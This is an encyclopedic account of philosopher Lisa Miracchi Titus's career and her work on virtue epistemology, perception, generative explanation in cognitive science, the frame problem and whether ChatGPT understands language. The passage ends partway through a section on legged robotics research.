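# Lisa Miracchi Titus: her career and her philosophy of knowledge, mind and artificial intelligence

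## Education and career: Rutgers, Pennsylvania, Denver and Meta

Lisa Miracchi Titus is an American philosopher who has written on knowledge, perception, the nature of mind, and what it would take for a machine to have a mind. Since 2024 she has worked as an AI policy manager at Meta. Before that she taught at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where she did most of her philosophical work, and then at the University of Denver. She has left both universities, although some university web pages still list one or the other post as current.

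Her early papers were in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. In them she argued that to know something is to exercise an ability to know. She later asked how minds arise from brains, bodies and surroundings that are not themselves minds, and pursued the question in a robotics laboratory. In 2023 she published a paper arguing that ChatGPT probably does not understand the words it produces.

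Titus published as Lisa Miracchi until about 2022 and then as Lisa Miracchi Titus, and at Meta she goes by Lisa Titus, so anyone looking for her work has to search under more than one name. Her name also varies between catalogues. At Rutgers University, where she earned her doctorate, the philosophy department's list of graduates has her dissertation under Titus, and the library has it under Miracchi.

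### Harvard and Rutgers

She received an A.B. from Harvard in 2009 and a PhD in philosophy with a certificate in cognitive science from Rutgers in 2014, according to CU Boulder's profile *Lisa Miracchi*. Her advisers at Rutgers were Ernest Sosa and Brian McLaughlin. Sosa is the leading figure in virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities. McLaughlin works mainly on the philosophy of mind.

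The 118-page dissertation, *Getting Things Done* (2014), draws on both fields. It is about achievement, Miracchi's term for the best possible performance in a domain. In perception, the achievement is perceiving things as they are. In inquiry it is knowing something, and in action it is intentionally accomplishing what one intends. The corresponding failures include hallucinations, justified but false beliefs, and unsuccessful attempts.

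Miracchi's "dual exercise account" holds that every exercise of an ability is, by its nature, either an achievement or a failure. She denies that people exercise abilities in a neutral way that might turn out well or badly. Philosophers have usually explained success and failure together, through something the two have in common. On the usual account, a person who sees a cup and a person who hallucinates one are in the same kind of mental state, visually representing a cup, and the difference lies in non-mental facts, such as whether a real cup is causing the experience. Beliefs and intentions are the common element in the usual accounts of knowledge and action. Miracchi sets out her general theory in one chapter, applies it to knowledge in a second, *Competence to Know*, and to perception in a third.

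### University posts

Titus's first appointment was at New York University, as Bersoff Assistant Professor and Faculty Fellow, a short-term position for philosophers just out of graduate school. She then joined the University of Pennsylvania as an assistant professor and later became an associate professor.

The order of her positions is more certain than the exact dates. *Lisa Titus*, her entry in The Org's online directory of company staff, lists her at New York University in 2014–15, at Penn from July 2015 to October 2022, and at Denver from July 2022 to July 2024. The Penn and Denver dates overlap by about three months, so it is safer to say only that she moved in 2022. Her arrival at Penn is better supported, because she listed Penn as her university on a December 2015 manuscript, *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem*, about whether a person deceived by a demon could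 still have justified beliefs.

At Penn she was a faculty affiliate of the General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception (GRASP) Laboratory and of MindCORE, the university's initiative for research on the mind. She worked with engineers who build legged robots. The philosophy department drew attention to her robotics work with a question from the campus newspaper, "What role does a philosopher play in building robots?"

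She also sat on the executive board of Penn's gender studies programme, for a term due to end in 2023, and advised graduate students on wellness. According to the University of Pennsylvania's profile *Lisa Miracchi*, she argued that feminism, anti-racism and social justice belong in even the most abstract scientific and philosophical theorizing. The profile also describes her defence of a "generative" method for cognitive science and AI research, in which researchers look for the ways non-mental things together give rise to mental ones.

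While an associate professor at Penn, she was also a visiting scholar in the philosophy department at the University of Colorado Boulder. Her research topics at the time included the ethics of autonomous weapons, the social effects of the widespread feminization of AI, and how best to think about complexity in the behaviour of animals and machines.

Her largest project in these years was a book on the distinction between artificial and human intelligence. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, gave her a fellowship to research and write it, under the project title *New Foundations for the Study of Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, according to Penn Almanac's notice *Lisa Miracchi*. According to CU Boulder's notice, the book was tentatively titled *More Intelligent Agents* and would develop a systematic approach to intelligence and its explanation, and make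 it easier to bring ethical and feminist concerns into the science. Both notices describe the book as unfinished and give no publisher or publication date. The biography she has used since joining Meta does not mention a book.

The fellowship supported at least one finished paper. Titus thanks the Endowment for it in the first footnote of *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024). The article appeared online in *Cognitive Systems Research* on 20 September 2023 but belongs to a 2024 volume, so some references give one year and some the other.

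By then she was at Denver. Rutgers lists the post as tenured, while The Org lists her as an assistant professor until September 2023 and an associate professor afterwards. She presented the ChatGPT argument to other philosophers on 5 October 2023 in a talk at Colorado State University, *What does ChatGPT Understand?*, which ended with the argument's implications for AI research and the ethical use of AI.

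Around the same time she edited a collection of essays, *Mental Action and the Conscious Mind*, with Michael Brent. Like her, Brent taught philosophy at Denver and went into industry, where he worked on responsible AI at Microsoft and Boston Consulting Group, according to the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln.

### Meta

Titus joined Meta in 2024, in July according to The Org. ConnectSafely, an American online safety organisation, says she leads her team's policy development on AI for young people, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the value of AI, and its social and economic effects. It also describes her academic work on AI as a collaboration with engineers, scientists, and experts in law and policy.

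ConnectSafely is the official US host of Safer Internet Day, an annual event that more than 100 countries observe. The 2026 programme lists Titus as a participant. The meeting took place on 10 February in Sacramento, near the California State Capitol. According to ConnectSafely's *Building a Safer Internet* (2026), high school and college students met lawmakers, educators, researchers, law enforcement leaders and technology executives there. Meta, Google, OpenAI and TikTok, among other companies, sent representatives. ConnectSafely had announced panels on which young people and policymakers would question executives from OpenAI, Google and Meta about how to shape the technology together. Working groups were to draft recommendations, which the organisers planned to share with companies, lawmakers, schools and families.

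Meta's positions on AI are not a reliable guide to her own philosophical views, or vice versa, because a policy manager works out positions for an employer. She also submitted her article arguing against ChatGPT's understanding in February 2023, well over a year before she worked for a company that builds language models.

### Competence, semantic content and language models

A *competence*, as Miracchi Titus uses the term throughout her work, is an ability whose exercise makes a certain kind of success sufficiently likely in the agent's circumstances. A good typist has one because she hits the right keys nearly all the time on an ordinary keyboard, even if she occasionally slips. If somebody rearranges the keys, the same finger movements will produce nonsense, so whether she is likely to succeed depends on her surroundings as well as on her. Success can also come from luck without competence,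 as when a cat walks across the keyboard and happens to type the word "as" but has no competence to spell. The definition does not specify how likely success must be, and any theory built on it has to address that question.

*Semantic content* is what a word, sentence or mental state is about, or how it represents the world. "The shop shuts at six" and its French translation have the same content but different formal properties, such as which letters occur, in what order, and how often. A photocopier reproduces a page's formal properties, and the page's content plays no part in how it does so. Content does seem to play a part in what people do. If someone needs milk and believes that the shop shuts at six, they will start to hurry at ten to six, and it is natural to explain the hurrying by what the belief is about.

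Titus asks whether an AI system is like the person or like the photocopier, and she also puts the question in everyday terms, such as "Does the AI know what it's saying?" She assumes that humans and many other animals have semantic understanding and that laptops, toasters, bacteria and trees do not, with the hard cases in between.

The *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has drawn the most attention. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "the shop shuts at", a model might give "six" a probability of 0.3, "five" a little less, and "purple" almost zero. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random, so its first predictions are worthless.

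Training improves them by repeating a simple procedure over an enormous amount of text. A computer feeds the model a passage someone has written, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right word. If the right word is "six", the penalty is about 1.2 if the model assigned it a probability of 0.3 and about 0.1 if it assigned 0.9. The computer then changes each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to the next passage.

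Nobody has to label the text or tell the model what any word refers to. But grammar, facts about shops and the point the writer wants to make all affect which word comes next, so a model that predicts well must in some way reflect much of this. Titus and her opponents disagree about whether that could amount to understanding. After training a chatbot on prediction, developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, and recent systems go through far more of this later training than ChatGPT had in 2023.

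### Main publications

The works up to 2020 carry the name Lisa Miracchi, and the last two Lisa Miracchi Titus.

- 2014: *Getting Things Done*, doctoral dissertation, Rutgers University
- 2015: *Competence to Know*, in *Philosophical Studies*
- 2015: *Knowledge Is All You Need*, in *Philosophical Issues*
- 2017: *Perception First*, in *The Journal of Philosophy*
- 2017: *Generative Explanation in Cognitive Science and the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, in *Philosophical Perspectives*
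- 2019: *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research*, in *Philosophical Psychology*
- 2020: *Updating the Frame Problem for Artificial Intelligence Research*, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*
- 2020: *Examples of Gibsonian Affordances in Legged Robotics Research*, with Sonia Roberts and Daniel Koditschek, in *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*
- 2023: *Mental Action and the Conscious Mind*, edited with Michael Brent
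- 2024: *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, in *Cognitive Systems Research*

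## Knowledge and perception as exercises of competence

A true belief is not always knowledge. Someone who correctly guesses that a coin will land heads did not know that it would. For much of the twentieth century, the standard view was that a true belief is knowledge if it is also justified, meaning that the believer has good enough grounds for it. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described justified true beliefs that are not knowledge. Philosophers now use the term *Gettier case* for a case in which someone's justified belief is not knowledge because it is true by luck.

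In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The employer has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His conclusion is true, and he reached it sensibly, but he does not know it.

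### The competence to believe truly

Ernest Sosa, Miracchi's adviser, and his fellow virtue epistemologist John Greco deal with such cases by asking why the belief is true. They hold that a belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence to believe truly. Sosa compares this to archery. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it comes from the archer's skill, and *apt* if it hits because of that skill. In *Knowing Without Having the Competence to Do So*, Jaakko Hirvelä, who accepts neither Sosa's theory nor Miracchi's, describes a master archer whose arrow is blown off course by one gust of wind and back on course by another. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the archer's skill does not explain the hit.

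Smith is in the same position. He is competent at judging what people tell him and at drawing inferences, and he uses both competences well. They led him to his conclusion through beliefs about Jones, but the conclusion is true because of two facts about Smith himself that played no part in his reasoning. His belief is accurate and adroit but not apt, so it is not knowledge. As Turri notes in *Manifest Failure* (2011), Linda Zagzebski had given much the same diagnosis, that people in Gettier cases believe the truth, but not because of their intellectual virtues.

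In *Competence to Know* (2015), Miracchi argues that this explanation, which depends heavily on the word "because", fails in principle. As Hirvelä reconstructs her argument, no general relation between exercising a competence to believe truly and ending up with a true belief is enough to make the belief knowledge. Miracchi supports this with two cases in which the believer's luck, unlike Smith's, is systematic.

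In one case, a person looks across a field, mistakes a sheepdog for a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, and the dog would not be there if there were no sheep. The same mistake in that field would therefore produce a true belief every time, but the person still does not know that there is a sheep. In the other case, a speaker tries to deceive a listener by asserting something she believes is false. Because a third person has already lied to her about it, what she says is true. The listener trusts her in the ordinary way and forms a true belief, but he does not have knowledge either.

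Hirvelä thinks that Sosa can answer both. Sosa requires perceptual knowledge to rest on an apt perceptual experience, and an experience that represents a dog as a sheep is not apt. For testimony he requires competence from the speaker as well as the listener, and someone who is trying to say something false is not testifying competently. These replies handle the two cases, but one is a condition on perception and the other a condition on testimony, and Miracchi's complaint was about the lack of a general relation. Sosa's defenders could require every step on the way to the belief to have succeeded, but that is too strict, because people can sometimes gain knowledge by reasoning from a false belief. For example, a lecturer who counts 53 people in a room of 52 still knows that 100 handouts will be enough. Turri wants any solution to the Gettier problem to allow for this possibility.

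### The competence to know

Miracchi's replacement is *direct virtue epistemology*, on which knowledge is the exercise of a competence to know, not a true belief produced by a competence to believe truly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* states her reliability condition as a conditional probability. An ability to know is a competence only if

P(S knows that p | S exercises the ability) ≥ t

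where S is the person, p is what she believes, and t is whatever level counts as sufficiently high. The probability is objective: it depends on the person and her circumstances, and not on how confident she feels. Nobody supplies a figure for t. Hirvelä observes that the bar varies with the task, since a good baseball player may miss most fastballs, while eyesight that misled its owner half the time would not be a competence at all.

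The traditional theory uses the same formula but replaces "knows" with "believes truly", and the two can give very different results. Imagine a person who always mistakes sheepdogs for sheep, in a country where sheepdogs are always near a flock. She is highly reliable on the traditional measure, because nearly all her beliefs about where there are sheep are true, but hardly any of them are knowledge, so Miracchi's measure gives her no competence.

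A competence can fail because t can be less than 1. Suppose someone can tell from the road whether a shop is open by whether its lights are on, and this gives her knowledge nine times in ten. Of a hundred such beliefs, about ninety will be knowledge. Seven others might be false because a cleaner has the lights on after closing time. The last three might be true only by luck, because the cleaner switched the lights on but the owner happened to open early. These three are Gettier cases. On Miracchi's account, all hundred beliefs are justified, because a belief is justified when it is an exercise of a competence to know, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

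She calls the ninety successes *manifestations* of the competence and the ten failures *degenerate exercises*. This is the dual exercise account from her dissertation, applied to knowledge, and it makes the successes basic. A competence to know must have manifestations but can lack degenerate exercises. For instance, some philosophers think that a person who reasons "I think, therefore I am" cannot go wrong, so that competence would have no degenerate exercises. A failure counts as an exercise of the competence only because of how it departs from the conditions in which the person would have known.

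In Miracchi's own paper, a justified belief *is* an exercise of the ability, whereas the encyclopedia describes it as *produced by* one. This matters because, on the encyclopedia's wording, knowledge and error could still have a neutral product in common, the belief. Miracchi explains belief in terms of knowledge, as by nature a mental performance that aims at knowing. Unjustified beliefs also aim at knowing, but they are not exercises of a competence. She also holds that knowledge is a mental state in its own right, whereas on traditional theories it is a belief plus conditions outside the mind.

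The account is plainly circular. It explains knowledge by a competence to know, which it explains in turn as a competence whose exercise is likely to result in knowledge. This would defeat the account if Miracchi were trying to explain knowledge in simpler terms, as the traditional theories do. She thinks that cannot be done, and that knowledge is the basic notion from which the others derive. Instead, she explains the ways of falling short of knowledge in terms of knowledge, and justification in terms of both. Her account can therefore be wrong about particular cases despite being circular, and critics have looked for such cases.

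### The deceived duplicate

The best known of these comes from Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen, who in 1983 asked readers to imagine that a demon or malevolent scientist had made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable, while everything still seemed to us exactly as it does now. If justification requires reliability, none of the beliefs we formed would be justified. Lehrer and Cohen found this unacceptable, because we would be reasoning just as well as before. This *new evil demon problem* arises for Miracchi's formula because the probability that the demon's victim knows anything about the world around her is close to zero.

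One response is to say that the story is impossible. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's relations to her surroundings. On this view, a brain that had always been in a vat and had never interacted with a tree could not have our thoughts about trees. According to the encyclopedia, Miracchi rejects the possibility of the case or at least strongly doubts it. In *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem*, Miracchi does think it impossible, but she denies that this settles the matter. The story only has to be conceivable, because its purpose is to separate in thought how a person reasons from how reliably she is connected to the world, even though the two may never be separate in fact. If her reasoning still seems to matter when we imagine her without that reliable connection, a theory of justification has to account for it.

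She illustrates this by comparing several victims. A careful thinker and a lazy, wishful one are equally unreliable in the demon's world, but the careful one is still doing better. Miracchi argues that the careful victim is getting something right and is not just less to blame. She is replying to Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn, who say that the victims merely have an excuse for their beliefs.

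Miracchi's third victim values racial equality but ignores the evidence that police treat Black and white citizens differently. When a friend worries about her Black son being out at night, this person assures her that he will be fine as long as he does nothing wrong. The person cannot detect any flaw in her thinking from the inside, but her belief is still not rational. So it is not enough either that the reasoning seems in order to the reasoner. Most good reasoning is not deductive, and whether an inductive method or a rule of thumb is good depends on whether it gets at the facts in the reasoner's world. That makes it hard to describe even the reasoner's own perspective without referring to the world around her.

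Miracchi's solution borrows Thomas Hurka's idea in ethics that it is good to value good things properly, as well as to do them. A journalist who writes about a homeless shelter values its work, even if the article brings in no donations. Miracchi argues that a rational believer likewise properly values knowledge in forming her belief. She believes as she does because she competently takes that way of believing to be a way of knowing. She needs no theory about it. Someone can infer that the shop is shut from "if it's Sunday, the shop is shut" and "it's Sunday", and be guided by the validity of the inference, without being able to say what makes it valid. When a rational believer goes wrong through bad luck, she suffers something like an optical illusion, because the competence that usually gives her knowledge makes a faulty way of believing look like a good one.

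This gives Miracchi two senses of justification. *Externalists* tie justification to a reliable connection with the world, and an exercise of competence is justified in this sense because it is likely to be knowledge. *Internalists* tie justification to the subject's perspective, and an exercise of competence is justified in this sense because the subject values knowledge properly in exercising it. A lifelong brain in a vat has no competence, so it is justified in neither sense. It strikes us as rational because we imagine it with a careful thinker's perspective and credit it with the proper valuing of knowledge that belongs to that perspective.

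This is ingenious, but in any case that could really happen, the two senses apply to exactly the same beliefs, because both require an exercise of competence. The second sense therefore does not help with deceived people whose situations are possible, such as Christoph Kelp's example of someone whose brain has only recently been put in a vat. She has dealt with trees and hands all her life, so the argument that she could not think about them does not apply. Kelp holds that she keeps her ability to know by looking and that her beliefs are still justified, although the ability almost never yields knowledge in her new circumstances. Miracchi says in a footnote that recent envatment does not change the moral of the story, but she does not argue for this.

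Kelp's objection also works without a vat. Suppose a person grew up among beech trees and can recognise them by sight. She unknowingly moves to a place where there are only elms, which she cannot tell from beeches. She looks at an elm and believes there is a beech nearby. Her belief seems as sensible as any she formed at home, but the probability that she knows, given that she exercises her ability here, is close to zero. If the formula applies to her present surroundings, as the encyclopedia takes it to, her belief is not justified.

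Miracchi could answer that the woman still has her competence but that it fails in the elm wood. Her description of failures as departures from the conditions for success allows for this. But then the formula has to refer to the surroundings where the woman acquired her ability, and the recently envatted brain would be justified for the same reason. Miracchi would also have to say how long someone can live among elms before that becomes normal for them. Kelp avoids the question by dropping the reliability requirement and asking only that the belief come from an ability to know. His view has its own difficulty, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a gymnast who has lost a leg and can no longer do a backflip. A brain without eyes may likewise have lost the ability to know by looking.

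### Ignoring misleading evidence

A different objection concerns people who know something and then learn of a reason to doubt it. Suppose a visitor looks at a red wall in ordinary light and sees that it is red. Someone who seems trustworthy then tells her, wrongly, that red lamps are shining on it. If she still believes that the wall is red, most philosophers would say that she is no longer justified. Yet she formed her belief by exercising a competence to know, which seems to be all that Miracchi's account requires.

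Miracchi's own text contains a better answer than the encyclopedia's account of her view. She applies her account to keeping a belief as well as to forming one. She says that a competent believer is drawn to take objections seriously, and to revise her view or find fault with the apparent counterevidence. A visitor who dismisses the warning has stopped exercising her competence, so her belief is no longer justified.

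The drawback is that the visitor can no longer know that the wall is red, since Miracchi holds that knowledge is itself an exercise of competence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that stubborn believers like the visitor may well still know, however unreasonable they are. Hirvelä discusses this as one of several cases of knowledge without a competence to know.

### Knowing without a competence, and competence without skill

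Hirvelä's general argument is that people can succeed at things they are not competent to do. A novice at pool might pocket every striped ball with a single shot, but nobody would conclude that she has a competence to do it. If people can also succeed at knowing, it should be possible to know without a competence to know.

Kelp had tried to block this argument by finding activities in which success requires competence. He suggested that an official can marry a couple only by competently conducting the ceremony. Hirvelä replies with the example of an official who usually forgets some of the essential words but says them all on one occasion. The couple are married, although the official had no reliable disposition to marry couples.

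Miracchi can resist the comparison with the pool shot more easily than Kelp can. Anyone can see whether the balls have gone in without knowing anything about the player's skill. On Miracchi's theory, knowledge can't be identified independently of competence in this way, because knowledge is an exercise of competence. That blocks the argument by analogy, but she still has to deal with cases that look like knowledge without competence.

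Hirvelä's best example is a long deduction. Suppose a student attempts a 200-step proof and has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right. Her chance of completing it without a mistake is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If she happens to get every step right, following the rules of logic each time, it seems that she knows the conclusion. But she would usually have failed, so she lacks the competence to carry out proofs of this length.

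Miracchi might reply that the student exercises a competence two hundred times, once at each step, and that this is enough. A competence at single steps of logic is general, so it avoids Hirvelä's warning against describing competences so narrowly that success is built into them, as if anyone who hit a target once had a competence to shoot at exactly that angle with exactly that force. But the reply still needs an account of how knowledge at each step produces knowledge of the conclusion, and the reliability formula does not provide one.

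Horst, in *Is Epistemic Competence a Skill?*, questions the comparison with archers and chess players that runs through this tradition, and he names Miracchi among those who rely on it. He argues that skilled people respond to what their skill calls for only if they want to pursue its aim, whereas competent believers respond to sufficient evidence whatever they want. A skilled player can see the winning move and decline to make it, perhaps because the opponent is a sore loser, and be no less skilled. But a competent believer who watched the 2016 American election results come in could not put off believing that Donald Trump had won until the morning to get a good night's sleep. If she had managed to, it would have shown a defect in her competence. In this respect, Horst argues, epistemic competence is like a virtue such as kindness, since a person who sees that someone needs help and regularly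 does not feel like giving it is not kind.

Horst's argument is a stronger objection to the sporting comparisons than to direct virtue epistemology itself, and he says it is independent of the dispute over whether the relevant competence is to know or to believe truly. Miracchi had already written that the competent believer follows the evidence even when she would rather not, and had compared this believer to a morally virtuous person who is simply drawn to do what is right.

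### Perception first

In *Perception First* (2017), Miracchi explains illusion, hallucination and perceptual experience in terms of perception, much as she explains belief and justification in terms of knowledge. Most philosophers of perception start instead from the experience that seeing a cup and hallucinating one are supposed to have in common.

Her theory, which she calls the Competence View, treats perception as an activity that is directed at a target and manifests the perceiver's perceptual competence. Such an activity can hit or miss its target, which is meant to explain how perception can be accurate or inaccurate without starting from an inner picture that might or might not match the world. The theory also gives a role in perceiving to the perceiver, who might otherwise seem only to receive experiences.

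Her dissertation had already classed illusions as failures in perception. A straight stick half under water, for instance, looks bent. People locate things by the direction from which light reaches their eyes, which works well in air, but light changes direction as it leaves the water. The competence that lets them see the shape of a stick on land also explains why this one looks bent. Miracchi points out that much vision science studies illusions because they reveal how accurate perception works.

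Hirvelä claims that people can succeed at anything without being competent at it, and notes that this would be a problem for this theory too. Suppose someone's damaged eyes work properly for one second a day. It is natural to say that she sees what is in front of her during that second, although nearly all her other attempts to see fail. Miracchi could reply that the person has the competence for that second, but then competences can come and go very quickly, and it is less clear how much they explain.

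Miracchi also argues that the Competence View can explain as much as theories that start from experience, which are usually paired with cognitive science. Perception can come first and still be explained further, and she holds that cognitive science should help explain what about us enables us to perceive.

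## How minds arise, and what robots lack

Miracchi's interest in what enables people to perceive and know things led her to cognitive science, and then to robots. In 2016 she told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, that she wanted to understand how a thinking being can come from unthinking parts such as neurons. Neurons plainly help us think, but it is much less clear how they do so together with the rest of the body and its surroundings. Robots are useful for studying this because they are simple, precise systems that researchers can easily manipulate, while rebuilding an animal with one feature changed is far harder.

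She also thought that the robots of the time lacked goals, which all intelligent creatures have. Someone making coffee experiences measuring out the grounds and pouring the water, and her actions are directed at the coffee she wants. Philosophers call this directedness *intentionality*. Roboticists were mostly programming robots to represent goals, and Miracchi objected that representing a goal is not the same as having one. A delivery robot might store the coordinates of a kitchen and steer towards them, but it does not follow from its representing a destination that it wants to get there.

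### Generative explanation

An engineer can make little use of the distinction without some way of studying how a system comes to have goals. Miracchi proposed one in her 2017 paper on the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining how physical processes could give rise to experience. She calls it *generative explanation*, an account of how non-mental features of brain, body and surroundings together give rise to mental ones. One thing generates another when the second exists in virtue of the first.

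Miracchi takes causal explanation as her model. Scientists discovered that smoking causes lung cancer by measuring the two separately and finding that one made a difference to the other, without concluding that cancer is a kind of smoking. Similarly, she wants cognitive scientists to describe mental states in mental terms and the brain, body and surroundings in their own terms, and then find out which changes in the brain, body or surroundings make a difference to mental states. On her view, they do not need to define the mind in non-mental terms at the start or the end.

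Miracchi opposes *computationalism*, the view that mental states and processes are identical to computational ones. On that view, remembering where you parked is the same thing as running a certain computation. Miracchi instead treats the computation as part of the explanation for the remembering, which is what researchers want to explain. Treating the two as identical from the outset assumes an answer to the question of how they are related.

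Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, supports this with the example of body temperature. Animals keep their temperature within a safe range through many mechanisms, and when one fails, another usually makes up for it. Interfering with a single mechanism therefore tends not to stop the animal from regulating its temperature, whereas losing the whole capacity can kill it. The capacity has different causes and effects from the mechanisms, so she concludes that it is not identical to them, although it depends on them.

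A computationalist could reply that the capacity is identical to the whole coordinated system, including the way one part compensates for another. The example only rules out identifying the capacity with a single mechanism. Miracchi answers that the coordination also involves the body and the environment, so a mental capacity that worked like this would not be a process inside the head.

She develops the argument in her chapter of *Mental Action and the Conscious Mind* (Brent and Miracchi Titus, 2023), a collection of thirteen essays that she co-edited. Mental action covers the things people do in their minds, such as reasoning and attending. One question the collection raises is whether it reduces to states and events in which no agent does anything. Her chapter concerns the causal roles of the mental. She thinks researchers often infer too much from showing that they can alter a mental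 process by changing neurons or hormones. Nobody disputes that they can, but they go on to conclude that they have found the mechanism that performs the mental function. If a drug makes people reason badly, for example, that shows only that reasoning depends on brain chemistry.

Explanations of consciousness can involve a similar confusion. In an interview with Quartz, *Science can't totally explain consciousness, and it never will*, Miracchi separated the question of how consciousness affects our actions from the question of what makes us conscious. She said many neuroscientific theories answer both at once by giving consciousness a role described in purely neural or computational terms.

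She also doubts that scientists can set experience aside while they explain behaviour, as David Chalmers's division between "easy" and "hard" problems of consciousness suggests they can. Her example is a yoga pose balanced on the forearms, in which people are keenly aware of whether their weight is nearer their forearms or their fingertips. She points out that there is no evidence that anyone can do it unconsciously. Chalmers's defenders might answer that a robot with pressure sensors could hold the same balance. The dispute is over whether the robot would be doing the same thing as the person.

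Other philosophers have tried to give meaning, or content, a causal role in computation. Michael Rescorla argued in 2014 that, on a popular theory of causation, the content of some computational states has effects. Miracchi replied that his view still allows a purely formal description of everything such a state does. It therefore rules out the possibility she wants to investigate, that some regularities in what minds do can be stated only in terms of content.

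### A framework for artificial minds

Most AI research has aimed to build useful tools. *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) is about a different project, building an artificial agent that has a mind in the sense that humans and animals do. Miracchi calls this *artificial minded intelligence*. She wants a framework for it that leaves open whether mental processes are computational, lets researchers test rival hypotheses about how mental processes relate to computation, and brings existing approaches together. She argues that existing research does not do enough of this. For instance, researchers who define memory for past events as one particular computation have no way to compare that account with a competing one.

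Her method uses three models. An *agent model* describes the intelligent behaviour that researchers want to explain, in mental terms where necessary. A *basis model* describes the machine in computational and mechanical terms, along with its surroundings. A *generative model* connects the two by describing how changes in the basis affect the agent.

Miracchi had already explained knowledge as the exercise of a competence to know, and in her agent model she treats purposeful action in general as an exercise of competence. Animals often fail at what they seem to be trying to do, which looks like a problem for a theory that requires reliability. Most of a bird's songs, for example, may attract no mate. Miracchi replies that the bird may have no idea that singing attracts mates, and that its own purpose may be just to sing, which it does reliably.

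To give competence a mathematical form, she turns to the *Lyapunov function*, a tool engineers use to show that a system is stable. Let X* be the state the system should reach, and let L assign a number to each state X in a region around it. L is a Lyapunov function if

L(X*) = 0, L(X) > 0 for every other X in the region, and dL/dt ≤ 0 as the system moves.

The number thus works like a distance from success that never grows. For a marble in a bowl, L can be the marble's energy, which is zero when the marble rests at the bottom. If L always falls until the system reaches X*, the system will recover from any small enough push. The system is more robust if it can recover from a larger region. An engineer can describe this robustness without mentioning what the system is made of, which suits Miracchi's aim of describing behaviour separately from machinery.

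Such a function is much easier to define for reaching a kitchen than for watching out for predators. Miracchi concedes that applying the idea beyond space and time would take either heavy idealisation or much looser models, and adds that a failure to make it work would be informative. A more basic difficulty is that the marble meets the condition without having a goal. The mathematics can describe how robustly a system reaches a state, but something else has to show that reaching it is the system's own purpose. Miracchi also emphasises that agents, unlike marbles, act from a perspective, which the function does not measure.

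### The frame problem

In his essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett describes a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still making deductions, having just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can distinguish relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, ruling out thousands of irrelevant ones.

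The *frame problem* is how a system can use what is relevant to its situation without checking everything irrelevant. Engineers often use the name for the narrower logical problem of stating concisely what an action changes. Miracchi opens her 2020 paper with a passage from Dennett's essay and addresses the wider question of how to design a machine that uses information as competently as an intelligent agent does.

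Dennett thought the designer's task was to build internal items that affect one another as they should, given what they mean. Miracchi thinks the research went wrong here, because it replaces semantic generalisations, which relate things by their content, with formal ones. Her example of a semantic generalisation is that people bring a gift when a colleague invites them to dinner.

The invitation might come by email or in conversation, in many different words, and the guest might bring wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words might not be an invitation if the colleague is a close friend who wants advice on how to invite someone else, and the wine might not be a gift if the guest bought it on the way and means to keep it. The form of the invitation also doesn't predict what the guest will bring. Miracchi concludes that the only dependable rule is the one about invitations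 and gifts, and that no formal rule linking particular sights and sounds to particular movements could replace it.

Whether something is an invitation or a gift depends on how people are related to one another and to the world, but a computational process can be specified from its formal properties alone, with the world appearing only as inputs and outputs. She therefore expects formal substitutes to match the semantic rule only where designers tightly control the circumstances. Dennett's first robot would survive that room if it were given a rule to check what else is on the wagon, but the rule would not protect it if someone tied the bomb to the wagon with string.

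Miracchi argued that AI systems were brittle and specialised. She cited the difficulties robots had in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by a US military research agency, and how poorly neural networks transferred to new problems.

The dinner example shows that a short list of formal rules is not enough, but it does not rule out every formal process. A neuron responds only to the chemicals and voltages that reach it, yet people, whose brains consist of neurons, bring wine to dinner. Miracchi accepts something close to this. She is optimistic that engineers can solve the frame problem, and she expects computation to play a large part. In her revised version, the problem is how to organise computation, body and environment so that the whole system responds to meaning. But if formal parts can make up a flexible whole, their being formal cannot by itself explain why the robots of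 2020 were brittle, and the explanation must lie in how their designers put the parts together.

### Six projects with legged robots

Miracchi thought the only practical way to find the right organisation was to start with simple robots and build up. She took a first step with two Penn engineers, Sonia Roberts and Daniel Koditschek. They used the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an *affordance*, a feature of the environment that gives an agent an opportunity to act. Their 2020 paper, *Examples of Gibsonian Affordances in Legged Robotics Research*, describes six projects from one research group and argues that robots can exploit affordances without containing models of them.

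The first project dealt with running on sand. When a robot pushes off, its light foot sinks quickly before its heavier body starts to rise, and the energy lost to the sand increases with the square of the foot's speed. The engineers reduced this loss by making the leg resist more the faster the foot was sinking. The robot needed to sense its foot's speed and its distance from the ground, but needed no model of the sand.

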